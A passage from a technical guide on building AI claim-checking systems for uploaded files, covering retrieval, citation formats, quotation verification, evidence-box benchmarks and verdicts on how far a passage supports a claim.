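| Page images | Jina-v4 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Page images | ColEmbed-3B-v2 | 59.8 | |

Jina-v4 can search either text or images, so its two scores give the fairest comparison. Its image score is about seven points higher. BM25's score is misleadingly low for most uploads because the documents are in English and French, the queries are in six languages, and matching words seldom works across languages. BM25 should work far better for someone checking an English claim against an English contract.

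Even the best image model did worse on tables and pictures than on plain text, and worse still when the evidence was spread over several pages. Queries worded as questions did better than strings of keywords in nearly every category, which is why the queries for the water filter are questions. *NanoVDR* (2026) reports best scores of 57–59 for the first five results on this third version of ViDoRe, compared with more than 90 on the first version. An advertised ViDoRe score above 90 therefore almost certainly comes from the first version.

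### Reranking and deciding what to show

The first search has to be fast, so it usually compares the query with vectors computed in advance. A reranker is a slower model that reads the query together with each of the top candidates and then reorders the candidates. In the tests by Loison and colleagues, a text reranker raised Jina-v4's text search score by 13.2 points, enough to overtake every image search. The image reranker added 0.2 points on average and worsened results on four of the ten collections.

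A better ranking didn't lead to better answers, though. Loison and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro the retrieved pages for the hard questions, which none of six models could answer without the documents. Gemini answered 52.1% correctly from the reranked text, 54.5% from page images and 54.7% from a mixture of the two. It answered 64.7% correctly when given the right pages as images. For uploads with charts and complicated tables, it therefore makes sense to search both text and images and pass on results from each. For plain contracts and letters, BM25 and vector search followed by a text reranker should be enough.

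A search returns a top result even when the files contain nothing relevant. Its score is not a probability, so a developer cannot assume that 0.8 means "good". The developer can set a minimum score more reliably by collecting some claims with evidence in the files and some without, then finding the score that separates the two groups. A language model can then check whether each remaining passage concerns the same thing, quantity and period as the claim. It should not filter passages by whether they agree with the claim at this stage, because that would remove contrary evidence.

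### When the whole upload fits

If a user uploads one short report, the simplest solution is to put the whole text into the model's context (the material it can take in at once), so that no search can miss the right page. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) supports this choice for small uploads. Removing pages with necessary evidence greatly reduced accuracy, while adding irrelevant pages lowered it gradually and unevenly, with the biggest drop after the first three.

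In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding whole extra documents. They asked 270 questions about long PDFs converted to text, first with the source document alone and then with other documents of 10 to 40 pages beside it. None of the extra documents contained the answer.

| Documents in the context | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
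| Source alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and four unrelated documents | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Source and four on a similar topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

The losses range from less than one point to about six. For GPT-5 mini, documents on a similar topic caused larger losses than unrelated ones of the same length, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the results of the tests with two and four extra documents. Gemini's changes are too small to draw strong conclusions from.

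A few short files on different subjects can go into the context whole. Search becomes worthwhile when the files no longer fit, the cost of sending them with every claim matters, or several of them look alike. Even when all the files are in the context, the system should prompt the model about each part of the claim separately, since the model can overlook a relevant sentence.

### Files that look alike

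People often upload several drafts of a contract, or the same form from different years. A passage from the wrong document can match the claim almost perfectly and differ only in the number being checked.

The AI company Seekr studied this problem with US Treasury financial statements. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports that the company put 80 questions to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B under three conditions:

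| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Search across all the statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row counts only the questions that the models answered. Most of the drop there came from the search choosing the wrong record. The smaller drop in the middle row happened even though the models had been given the correct statement. Seekr traced which source had influenced each answer and found that the models sometimes relied on another year's statement. In such a case, the system could truthfully report that it had retrieved the right file and still base its verdict on the wrong one.

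The middle row calls for some caution because the drops amount to only eight of 80 questions for Llama and four for Qwen. Both models also date from late 2024, and current models may well confuse years less often. The finding about search is probably more useful, because even a newer model cannot use a statement it never receives.

Newer agents had much less trouble finding the right year in an even larger Treasury archive. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on 70 questions about 1,435 scanned volumes, most of them yearly editions of the same publication. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts and the worst in 16.7%. Every agent typically found a volume within a minute, because the file names included the type of document and the year, and the instructions explained the naming. The most common causes of failure were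 other problems, chiefly misread digits. The two studies used different models and questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the file names, but clear labels take little effort to add and are plainly useful.

Uploaded files often have uninformative names like "scan0012.pdf", but the software can read the title, date, version and organisation from the first pages and store them with every passage. If the claim includes a year, the software should search the files for that year first. If it doesn't and the files conflict, the software should give a separate result for each version or ask the user which one they mean.

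Filtering by year needs care when a later document changes an earlier one. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes a question about a company's disclosures for fiscal year 2025, where the search returned the right disclosure along with later news about export controls, and the system based its answer on the news. The developers added a rule to prefer evidence from the period in the question, and to send the case for review if later events would change the answer. The rule has to work differently for a contract that was signed in 2023 and later amended, because the system should check claims about the terms now in force against the latest amendment and claims about what the parties signed in 2023 against the original.

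Page numbers can also differ between copies of the same document. The test data for *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) placed the definition of personal data in the EU's data protection law on page 33, but a second annotator found it on page 3. Four of the five documents had mismatches like this. The paper does not establish the cause, but its data release now includes the exact PDFs because public copies can change. For uploads, the file fingerprint stored with each passage identifies the exact copy it came from.

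### Searching for contrary evidence

A query that repeats the claim favours passages that agree with it. For "The filter removes 95% of lead", the best match is likely to be a sentence in the report's summary that uses almost the same words. Suppose a table in the same report shows that, after 600 litres of use, the filter reduces lead from 150 to 45 micrograms per litre. That is a removal rate of 70%, but the table may not appear in the first five results because it contains neither "removes" nor "95%".

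Contrary evidence therefore needs its own queries. For the water filter, these could be:

- How much lead did the filter remove under each test condition?
- When did lead removal fall below 95%?
- What exceptions or limits apply to the lead results?

The first query is neutral and probably the most useful, because it doesn't depend on guessing how the contrary passage might be worded. The system should also reserve a few places in the final list for results from these searches. If it merges all the results and keeps the top five, the agreeing passages can push the others out again.

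Company reports often repeat the same fact. In those that Cho and Lee studied, 63.2% of the facts also appeared in another passage, compared with 1.4% on Wikipedia. A list of five search results may therefore contain the same statement five times, which looks like strong evidence but adds nothing. The software should first compare the numbers and conditions in similar passages, because a summary that gives 95% and a table that gives 91% are not duplicates. It should then group the passages that give the same fact and show one from each group.

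Better searching can also change how much sources appear to agree. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, a study of medical question answering with several sources, better retrieval revealed far more disagreement between the sources than earlier estimates had suggested. A search that finds no contrary passages may therefore simply have missed them.

### When the search finds nothing

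An empty search result can have several causes, and the user needs to know which one applies. In the archive that Tambi and colleagues used, Dropbox searched file names and text, but the scans had no searchable text. An agent searching for a phrase printed clearly on a page would get no results, even though the archive held the right volume. A product could easily turn that empty result into a statement that the files do not mention the subject.

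The system should use different messages for different situations:

| Message | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "Could not search these pages" | The software failed to extract usable text or images |
| "Nothing found" | The search covered readable pages, and no passage passed the cut-off |
| "Not mentioned in the files" | A model or person has gone through every page, and no page failed |
| "Contradicted by this passage" | A specific passage conflicts with the claim and has its own evidence link |

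When a search finds no evidence for a claim, the files may still contain some. Suppose that half of all claims have evidence in the files, that the search finds existing evidence 90% of the time, and that it never accepts a false match. Of 100 claims, the search correctly returns nothing for the 50 without evidence and misses the evidence for another 5, so about one in eleven empty results is wrong. If the search finds the full evidence only 73% of the time, as in the three-part example, about one in five of the claims for which it doesn't find a full set of evidence has one in the files.

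For a short upload, a model can reduce this risk by reading every page in batches and reporting anything relevant to each part of the claim. For a large archive that may cost too much, and if the search then turns up no relevant passages, the system can justifiably report only "nothing found".

Models also need to report when they find no relevant passage. Tambi and colleagues told the agents to say so if the archive did not contain an answer, yet in about three quarters of the failed attempts the agents gave a wrong number. In 36 attempts, Grok 4.7 gave a number before reading any page. Every question had an answer in the archive, and the scoring treated admitting failure the same as a wrong number, so the study does not measure how well agents recognise missing evidence. A developer can measure that by adding claims about subjects the files never mention.

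When a claim has several parts, the system should report the result for each one. For the water filter, it might report that it found a passage on lead removal, that the passage says "up to 95%" instead of 95%, and that it found nothing about household water. The user can then look for the missing test conditions without repeating the whole search.

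## Pointing to the exact quote or region

A search often returns a whole page or a long section, which is more than a reader can check at a glance. The model has to point to the sentence, table or part of an image that bears on the claim, and the software has to use that answer to highlight the right place. The citation format largely determines which mistakes the model can make and which of them the software can catch.

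### Four citation formats

A model could cite the row on warranty returns in the invented annual report in any of these ways:

| Format | What the model writes | What software can check | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| File or page number | "Annual report, page 15" | The page exists | A neighbouring page |
| Passage identifier | "Block 212" | The block exists | A valid label for the wrong block |
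| Verbatim quote | "Warranty returns 1,240 1,910" | The words occur in the file | Altered or invented words |
| Box coordinates | Four numbers marking a rectangle | The box fits on the page | A box around something else |

Page numbers are easy for a model to write but leave the most work to the reader. One page of a financial report can hold several tables with similar figures, and readers can't tell that a page number is wrong without checking the page.

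With passage identifiers, the software labels every block of the file before the model reads it, and the model answers with a label. The software then takes the quotation and the highlight from its own records, so the model cannot misquote. But the labels are arbitrary, so if the model writes "block 221" instead of "block 212", the reader sees a genuine passage that may have nothing to do with the claim.

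Software can check a quotation by searching the file for its words. This check is weak for short quotations, because a figure like "1,240" may appear on a dozen pages. The four coordinates of a box can mark a single bar in a chart or a stamp on a scan, but they include no content that software could compare with the page.

For text, the safest choice is to ask the model for both a block identifier and a short quotation, then check that the quotation appears in that block. If the model cites block 221 instead of block 212, the quotation will be missing from block 221, and the software can search the other blocks for it.

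### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can cite passages as it writes a verdict, or a second step can find passages for the verdict afterwards. In early tests by Gao and colleagues, attaching passages afterwards did much worse. Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found a more even trade-off across four datasets. Attaching citations afterwards covered more statements, while citing during writing was more precise. They found that search quality mattered most under both approaches, and they recommend attaching citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses but citing during writing for strict claim verification.

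That exception makes sense for uploaded files. Readers can see when a citation is missing but usually can't tell when one is wrong, so a system that leaves some verdicts uncited is safer than one that cites a passage for every verdict. A second search can still help with the uncited verdicts, as long as it can return no passage.

### What the main providers return

Developers who use a provider's built-in citation feature get different amounts of location information depending on the company.

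Anthropic's feature comes closest to using passage identifiers. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software extracts the text of a PDF and splits it into sentences. Claude then writes its citations in an internal format, and the software converts each one into the cited text and a page range, so Claude does not have to retype the text. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current version leaves that sentence out but describes the same mechanism.

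Even as originally worded, the guarantee meant only that a link led to text that existed in the supplied documents. Claude could still cite the wrong sentence, or one that supported only part of the claim. The feature also depends on extracted text, so it cannot cite images or scans without a text layer, which rules out many uploads.

Claude may also return a statement with no citation. Anthropic warns that prompting for only JSON, a common format for structured data, can produce few or no citations, and advises developers to check that every extracted value has one. The end page in a cited page range is exclusive, so a range from 5 to 6 means page 5 alone. A program that treats both numbers as cited pages will send readers to a page Claude did not cite.

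A page range is not precise enough to highlight a table row. But developers can divide the document into their own blocks, and Claude then cites a block by its number. If the blocks come from a layout parser, the software can look up the cited block's stored bounding box and draw the highlight without asking Claude for coordinates.

Google's File Search tool attaches the file name to each citation. *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal* (Solovyev and Dwivedi, 2026) announced the addition of page numbers in May 2026. Google says that a response "may include" the page, so software has to handle citations without one. An image citation contains an identifier that lets the software download the exact piece of the image. Developers can also attach details such as a year or an author to each file and get them back with the citation, which helps when a user uploads several editions of one report.

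OpenAI's file search gives less detail, with citations in one documentation example that include a file name, a file identifier and an index number, but no page or quotation. According to OpenAI's *File search*, the tool returns the passages it found only if the developer requests them. Anyone building an evidence checker on this tool should request them, because otherwise the software has to search the whole file for the passage the model might have been citing.

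Developers can also design their own format. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* explains how to make a model write a source label with a range of lines, such as lines 8 to 13. The model writes the range itself, so the software still needs to confirm that those lines exist and show the reader what they contain. *RAG Citations*, from the AI company Cohere, describes citations that refer to each supplied document by an identifier the developer can choose. A developer who supplies every passage as a separate document can therefore trace a citation back to the passage's stored location.

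### The verbatim check

When the model writes the quotation itself, the software should compare it with the stored text before anyone sees it. Searching for the identical string rejects many good quotations, because text extraction adds line breaks, splits words and changes punctuation. The software therefore has to ignore some differences, and it matters which ones.

| Difference | Ignore it? | Reason |
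|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces and line breaks | Yes | Extraction often adds them |
| Curly or straight quotation marks | Yes | They mean the same |
| A hyphen at the end of a line | Yes, after trying both forms | "fil-ter" should lose its hyphen and "well-known" should keep it |
| Capital letters | Only in ordinary words | mW is a milliwatt and MW a megawatt |
| An ellipsis | Under conditions | The missing words may matter |
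| A digit, minus sign, decimal point or unit | No | Each can change the result |
| A missing or added word | No | The word may be "not" |

Removing all punctuation before the comparison is a tempting shortcut, but it also removes decimal points and minus signs.

If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the software can split it there and search for each piece separately. Each piece should be several words long, and the pieces should appear in the source in the same order and within one passage. Otherwise, a model could assemble almost any sentence from fragments of a long report.

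An ellipsis can mislead even when a quotation meets these conditions. The invented test report contains the sentence "In bench tests at pH 7, the filter removed up to 95% of dissolved lead." A model could quote it as "the filter removed … 95% of dissolved lead". Both pieces are verbatim and in order, but omitting "up to" makes a maximum look like a typical result. Displaying the full sentence around the quotation lets the reader see what the model left out.

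The check can end in several ways:

- If the words occur in the cited passage, the quotation passes. The software should then display its stored text instead of the model's copy, so that any difference it ignored disappears.
- If they occur only on another page or in another file, the citation is a misattribution. The software can move the link, but the system should judge the passage again in its new context, because the same sentence may refer to a different product or year there.
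- If they occur in several places, the software needs the passage identifier or the surrounding words to choose between them.
- If they occur nowhere, the software can ask the model to try once more and then discard the quotation.

Passing the check establishes only that the words are in the stored text, OCR errors included.

### An audit of 1,338 quotations

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EVis+*, illustrate how a model quotes when it isn't forced to copy exactly. Their system helps geoscientists compare their own measurements with published research. It searches a collection of papers using OpenAI's tools, and GPT-5-mini writes up relevant findings, each with quotations and the titles of the papers they came from.

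The researchers audited all 1,338 quotations in 394 findings, drawn from eight collections in geoscience, architecture and computer science. For each quotation, a program used edit distance to find the most similar run of sentences in the papers, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and hyphens.

| Best match in the collection | Share of quotations |
|---|---|
| Word for word | 24.1% |
| At least 90% similar | 41.9% |
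| 60–90% similar | 26.8% |
| No adequate match | 7.3% |

Yang and colleagues count everything above the last row as found, which gives 92.7%. Of the 1,240 quotations found, the system credited 95.4% to the right publication. So about 88% of all the quotations were both found and credited to the right publication.

The 92.7% depends heavily on the 60% cut-off. Deleting "up to" from the sentence about the water filter leaves it about 91% similar to the original, so the audit would put it in the second row. Changing 95% to 85% would leave it about 99% similar. Passages in the third row are paraphrases presented as quotations, which a strict check would reject. The share that would pass a sensible strict check is therefore between 24% and 66%, since some of the near matches are probably faithful quotations that text extraction altered.

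GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and Zhang and colleagues got much better results with Claude Opus 5, which suggests that a stronger model with strict instructions would copy more accurately. Developers shouldn't rely on an average from either study, though. In the *EVis+* audit, the program found every quotation in two collections but only 76.2% in a collection on microalgae. In a hydrogeology collection it found 95.8%, but the system had credited only 82.6% of these to the right paper. Developers should run the same audit on documents like the ones their users will upload.

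The audit also accepted a quotation that did not fully support the claim. The system reported that carbon dioxide above 10% reduces algae growth, but the cited paper had tested only the 10% level.

### Scoring the answer and the box together

String comparison cannot check evidence that a model marks with a box on a page image. *CiteVQA* (Ma and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests this case. Its 711 PDFs, 451 in English and 260 in Chinese, come from a public web archive and cover seven fields. Just over half of its 1,897 questions come with a single document, and the rest with several.

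Drawing boxes by hand is slow, and people disagree about how much of a page to include, so software labelled the evidence:

1. A layout parser divided each page into elements, such as whole paragraphs, tables and figures.
2. Gemini 3 Flash went through the elements and collected sets of related facts, sometimes from different pages or documents.
3. A language model used each set to write a question and answer, following templates based on real questions.
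4. A model then tried to answer from the collected elements alone, and the researchers kept the question only if it succeeded. They also removed questions that another model could answer without any document.
5. The software hid one element at a time. If a model could no longer answer, that element became "crucial" evidence. Questions with no crucial element were dropped.

Hiding elements gives a clear reason for each label, which human annotators often can't give. But if two paragraphs in a set both contain the fact, hiding either one leaves the other, so neither counts as crucial. Experts who reviewed 200 of the questions rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5, so such problems seem to be uncommon in the questions that remain.

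To compare a model's box with the labelled one, the benchmark uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area the boxes cover.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the labelled paragraph is 100 units wide and 20 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 10 units too low. The boxes share an area of 1,000 and together cover 3,000, which gives an IoU of 0.33. *CiteVQA* requires at least 0.5, so this box fails.

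Intersection over union (IoU) doesn't always favor the box a reader would want. If the evidence is one row in a table of ten equal rows and the reference box covers the whole table, a box around that row has an IoU of 0.1 and fails. A box around the whole table passes, but the reader still has to find the row.

To earn credit on the joint score, a response needs an answer that a language model rates at least 4 out of 5. In addition, either its boxes must match at least 60% of the crucial elements, or the model must rate the cited regions at least 4 out of 5 as support for the answer. The second option means that good evidence outside the labelled boxes can also earn credit. On 200 responses, the model's average ratings differed from those of human experts by no more than 0.16 points on the five-point scale.

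| Model | Answer score | Joint score | Crucial evidence boxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 31.0% |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1 | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 7.7% |

GPT-5.4 gave the best answers in the test but came 17 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro when the score included evidence. Someone choosing between them on answer scores alone would pick the model that more often cites the wrong place. Evidence was harder to cite when a question needed several documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro boxed 68.9% of the crucial evidence when it was in one document and 55.3% when it was spread over several.

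Ma and colleagues sorted the failed responses by cause. Only 1% to 5% of them, depending on the model, had a box around the right target but with poorly placed edges. Another 35% to 52% pointed to the wrong page or the wrong element, and most of the rest gave wrong answers.

Image quality explains more, at least for some models. Most of the open models could not take in large images, so they received pages shrunk to at most 1,024 pixels on a side. When the researchers halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8, but its joint score fell from 22.5 to 11.8. A system that shrinks pages to save money can therefore lose nearly half its correct citations while its answers get only slightly worse. Low resolution doesn't explain Qwen3.6-Plus's poor results, since it received pages at the same full resolution as GPT-5.4.

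Gemini's lead may be partly due to the design of the test. Its models received the PDFs directly through Google's own interface while the others received page images, and a Gemini model had selected the evidence. The test also included no Claude model, and Google and OpenAI have released newer models since May, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model to buy now. The gap between how well models answer and how well they point to the evidence is a more useful finding, and anyone can test a new model for it.

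### Quoting first and locating afterwards

The open models' low scores could mean that they can't locate their evidence, or that they can locate it but can't express the location as coordinates. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) argue in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* that the second explanation accounts for much of the failure. They tested six open models on 719 single-document questions from *CiteVQA* for which they could obtain the original PDF and confirm that it contained the evidence.

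Each model answered the questions twice. The first time, it followed the benchmark's instructions and wrote coordinates. The second time, it wrote only text, and software found the location:

1. The model reads the page images and writes an answer with a list of quotations. For a table or figure, it can quote a cell, caption or note.
2. A layout parser divides the document into blocks, typically about 390.
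3. An embedding model converts every quotation, and a picture of every block, into vectors that it can compare. Using pictures helps with tables, and means that scans need no text layer.
4. The software compares each quotation with every block in the document, ignoring any page number the model gave.
5. It pairs quotations with blocks so that the total similarity is as high as possible and no block gets more than one quotation.
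6. The page and box of each chosen block become the citation.

When the models wrote coordinates, they marked at most 8.1% of the necessary evidence. When they used quotations instead, they marked between 25.9% and 46.9%. The share of correct answers that lacked adequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. Answer quality barely changed for five of the models and fell by about six points for the smallest, Qwen3-VL-8B.

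The new method adds a parser and a search model. Liu and colleagues ran several controls to test whether these alone could explain its results. The table shows the percentage of necessary evidence found under each control. It covers every response, including those the language model could not score, so the last column differs slightly from the figures above.

| Model | Own boxes | Boxes moved to nearest block | Search with the question | Search with question and answer | Quotations |
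|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

The second column shows the results when the model's boxes are given the edges of the parser's blocks. The results improve but stay well below those for quotations, so imprecise edges explain only part of the gap. The third column shows that searching with the question alone beats every model's own boxes by a wide margin. For Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, using quotations improves very little on searching with the question alone.

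Searching with the question and the model's finished answer, which attaches citations afterwards, did better than quotations for three of the six models. The two methods often succeeded on different questions. Always picking the better result for each question would give an average of 51.9% over these six models and a seventh that the researchers had trained, compared with 40.8% for the search alone. No real system can choose perfectly, but running both methods and comparing the results may still help. When both lead to the same block, the citation is probably more reliable.

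This reply is consistent with *CiteVQA*'s finding that wrong pages and wrong elements were far more common than imprecise boxes, because the format also affected which page a model cited. Qwen3-VL-8B cited the right page for 30.7% of the necessary evidence when it gave coordinates and 63.2% when it gave quotations. Some models also did not always give the boxes requested. Qwen3-VL-30B produced a readable box in only a third of its responses, and in many of the others it described the location by page number and section title. The benchmark has to count these descriptions as failures, although a person could have followed them.

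The argument applies only to models that have not learned to use coordinates. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 68.9% of the crucial evidence in single documents with coordinates, more than any of the six models marked with quotations, although it answered the full set of questions. Even with quotations, the best of the six lacked adequate evidence for 39% of its correct answers. Using quotations instead of coordinates recovers a good part of the loss for open models, but it doesn't make their citations reliable.

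### The limits of the parser and the match

A quotation can lead only to a region that the parser has marked out. Even if the software always chose the best block, it would find only 88.2% of the necessary evidence at the required overlap. This limit is less serious than it sounds, because nearly all of the missed elements lie inside a larger block, so the highlight would contain the evidence but cover too much of the page. A second, unrelated parser had almost the same limit, 87.8%.

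Quotations are less effective for locating figures than text. In a breakdown for three of the models, quotations led to between 38% and 44% of the necessary text passages, but only 10% to 20% of the figures. If a chart has no caption or label, the model has nothing to quote.

The most dangerous flaw is in the pairing step, which always returns a block. If the model produces a quotation that isn't in the document, the software highlights the block that most resembles it. The reader then sees a real region of the page, probably on the right subject, with no sign that the quotation never existed. In one failure that Liu and colleagues describe, the question was about the markers in a chart. The model described the chart instead of quoting the document, and the software matched that description to a heading on the previous page.

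Requiring a minimum similarity score helps only a little. For Qwen3.5-27B, keeping only the most similar fifth of the citations raised the share that pointed to necessary evidence from 30.6% to 43.6%. More than half of the closest matches still missed it, although some of these may have been useful passages not labelled as necessary in the benchmark.

A verbatim check would catch invented quotations, but it would also reject most of the quotations these models produce. Only 15% to 40% appeared word for word in a single block. Some of the others ran across two blocks, and many were loose copies that still led to the right region. When Liu and colleagues replaced vector comparison with word matching, recall fell by 4 to 12 points. A reasonable compromise is for the software to present the block as a quotation when the words match, and to omit the quotation marks and label the location as an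 estimate when only the meaning matches.

Claim checking should also allow several quotations to share a block. Two sentences from the same paragraph often support different parts of a claim, and the rule of one quotation per block forces one of them onto another block. In the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, about 16% of the necessary elements were lost because the right block had been assigned to a different quotation.

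Training can help a model cite more of the necessary evidence, but readers may not benefit. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward for correct answers whose cited regions were relevant and complete. The share of necessary evidence it found rose from 39.9% to 51.3%, mainly because it cited more regions. The average number of regions per response rose from 2.1 to 4.6, and the share of citations that matched labelled evidence fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When the researchers cut its citations back to the original number, it found less of the evidence than before training. A separate language model rated the additional regions as mostly relevant, but a person checking a claim would have about twice as many highlights to read.

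For charts and photographs, Liu and colleagues also mention letting the model name one of the parser's blocks. The software could print a number on each block in a copy of the page image, and the model would answer with that number. The model would then not need to give coordinates or quote a caption, and an invented number would not match any block on the page. The model could still choose the wrong block, so the reader should see the whole figure with its title and axis labels, not just the part that seems to agree with the claim.

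## Deciding how much of a claim a passage supports

Once the software has a genuine passage from the right place in the source, a model has to compare it with the claim. A passage that is only about the same topic as the claim is easy to mistake for proof of it.

### The four verdicts

The verdict depends on how many parts of the claim have support. Zhang and colleagues wrote definitions for the model that judged quotations in their clinical study, and these need little change for uploaded files:

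| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Fully supported | The evidence supports every part of the claim |
| Partially supported | The evidence supports at least one part but not all, and conflicts with none |
| Not supported | The evidence supports no part and conflicts with none |
| Contradicted | The evidence conflicts with at least one part |

If a passage conflicts with any part of a claim, the verdict is "contradicted", even if the passage supports every other part. For example, a claim with four correct parts and one wrong date is "contradicted", because a person who repeats the claim will repeat the date too. The system can make the verdict fairer by naming the part that conflicts.

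A passage can share most of its words with a claim and still give it no support. For example, "The filter removed 95% of chlorine" is no evidence that the filter removes 95% of lead. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to choose "not supported" when a claim attaches the words of the quotation to a different subject or condition. When the judge could not decide between two verdicts, it had to choose the one less favorable to the claim. The same rule makes sense for uploads, because a user who sees a wrong "fully supported" will probably not check further, while one who sees a wrong "partially supported" only has to look at the page.

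"Partially supported" is a broad category that includes both a claim that lacks evidence for one dosage and a claim whose passage covers only the background. The separate results for each part of the claim show the user which evidence is missing.

### Context that needs no evidence of its own

The model may use a document's headings, definitions and date to interpret a passage, as long as the evidence link includes them so that the reader can see them too.

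Some of the clinical questions described a patient, and Zhang and colleagues instructed the judge to treat the user's question as context but never as evidence. If the question is about a pregnant woman, the quotation does not have to repeat that she is pregnant, but the question cannot be used as evidence that a drug is safe for her.

This distinction is harder to make in claim checking because the user's message contains the claim being checked. Suppose a user writes, "We tested the filter on well water in March. Does the report show that it removes 95% of lead?" The first sentence helps the model find the right test, but it is not evidence that the laboratory used well water. If the report never describes the water, the system should list that detail as unconfirmed.

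Researchers disagree about how much outside knowledge to allow. Rashkin and colleagues let an ordinary listener do some reasoning, such as working out a musician's age from two dates. Zhang and colleagues barred their judge from using any outside knowledge. Buchmann and Gurevych expect a model to cite a document even for facts it could state without one, so answering their question about a coup requires a source for Kinshasa being the capital.

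A workable rule is to require a passage for any fact that a reader might have to look up, but not for arithmetic, unit conversions or the ordinary meanings of words. A model may convert 0.005 milligrams to 5 micrograms without a source, but the claim that 5 micrograms per litre is below the legal limit requires a passage that gives the limit.

### Combining several passages

In the simplest case, each passage covers a different part of the claim. Buchmann and Gurevych studied two harder cases: claims that depend on a chain of facts, where one document identifies what another is about, and claims that require a calculation from several facts, such as the time between two events.

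The invented annual report gives warranty returns of 1,910 for 2024 and 1,240 for 2025. It fully supports the claim "Warranty returns fell by 35% in 2025", even though that percentage doesn't appear in the file. The fall is (1,910 − 1,240) / 1,910, or 35.1%, and the system should show this calculation next to the link.

The same report gives sales of 88,400 filters in 2025. The 1,240 returns may include filters sold in earlier years, or even cartridges, so the table doesn't show how many of the filters sold in 2025 came back. It therefore doesn't support the claim "Of the filters sold in 2025, 1.4% came back under warranty", although both figures are genuine and 1,240 divided by 88,400 is 1.4%.

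A system can combine passages only if they concern the same thing, period and conditions, and it needs evidence for any connection between them. If one file reports that model A2 removes 95% of lead and another describes "our household filter", the system needs a passage that identifies the household filter as model A2. It must also consider conflicting passages, or it could judge a contradicted claim to be supported by combining only the passages that agree with it.

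### Kinds of overstated support

Zhang and colleagues distinguish four ways a claim can go beyond its quotation. Their judge first decides whether the point appears in the quotation at all. If it is missing, the fault is an added detail. If the claim goes further than the quotation on the same point, the fault is inflated strength, widened scope or an association presented as a cause. The table gives an invented example of each, along with two other common faults.

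| Fault | Passage | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Added detail | The filter reduces lead. | The filter reduces lead and fluoride. |
| Inflated strength | The coating may slow corrosion. | The coating slows corrosion. |
| Widened scope | In hard-water areas, replace the cartridge every two months. | Replace the cartridge every two months. |
| Association turned into cause | Households with the filter reported fewer stomach complaints. | The filter prevents stomach complaints. |
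| Wrong number, unit or date | Lead fell to 5 micrograms per litre. | Lead fell to 5 milligrams per litre. |
| Someone else's finding | The manufacturer reports 99% lead removal. | The laboratory measured 99% lead removal. |

Added details are the most common of the four kinds of shortfall in the clinical study, accounting for 2,725 of the 3,145 across all the models, or 87%. Inflated strength accounts for 293, widened scope for 115, and association turned into cause for 12. The mix probably depends on the documents. Guidelines mainly contain recommendations, so a collection of research papers would give models more chances to turn an association into a cause.

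The details that models add to a quoted passage are often plausible, which makes them hard to notice. Claude Opus 5 once advised telling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week. The quotation contained the advice and the dose, but not the week. GLM-5.2 gave doses for two statins and a cholesterol reduction of at least 50%. Its quotation named the two drugs as the preferred ones but included none of those numbers.

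Widened scope and added detail can look alike. A claim has widened scope if it drops a condition that the passage states, such as "in hard-water areas", and restoring the missing words fixes it. If the claim instead replaces that condition with one the passage never mentions, such as "in offices", it has an added detail and needs either another passage to support it or a correction.

If a claim gives a different number from the passage, the verdict is usually "contradicted", but only if both describe the same quantity. A figure for 2025 alone neither supports nor contradicts a claim about 2024. A result of 94.6% supports "about 95%", which allows for rounding, but conflicts with "at least 95%".

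Reports and scientific papers often describe earlier findings before presenting their own. A laboratory's report might repeat a manufacturer's figure of 99% in its introduction and give the laboratory's own, lower result ten pages later. The sentence in the introduction supports a claim about what the manufacturer reports, but not one about what the laboratory measured. If the user has also uploaded the manufacturer's study, the claim should link to it. Otherwise, the claim should name the manufacturer as the source.

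### The verdict on the water filter

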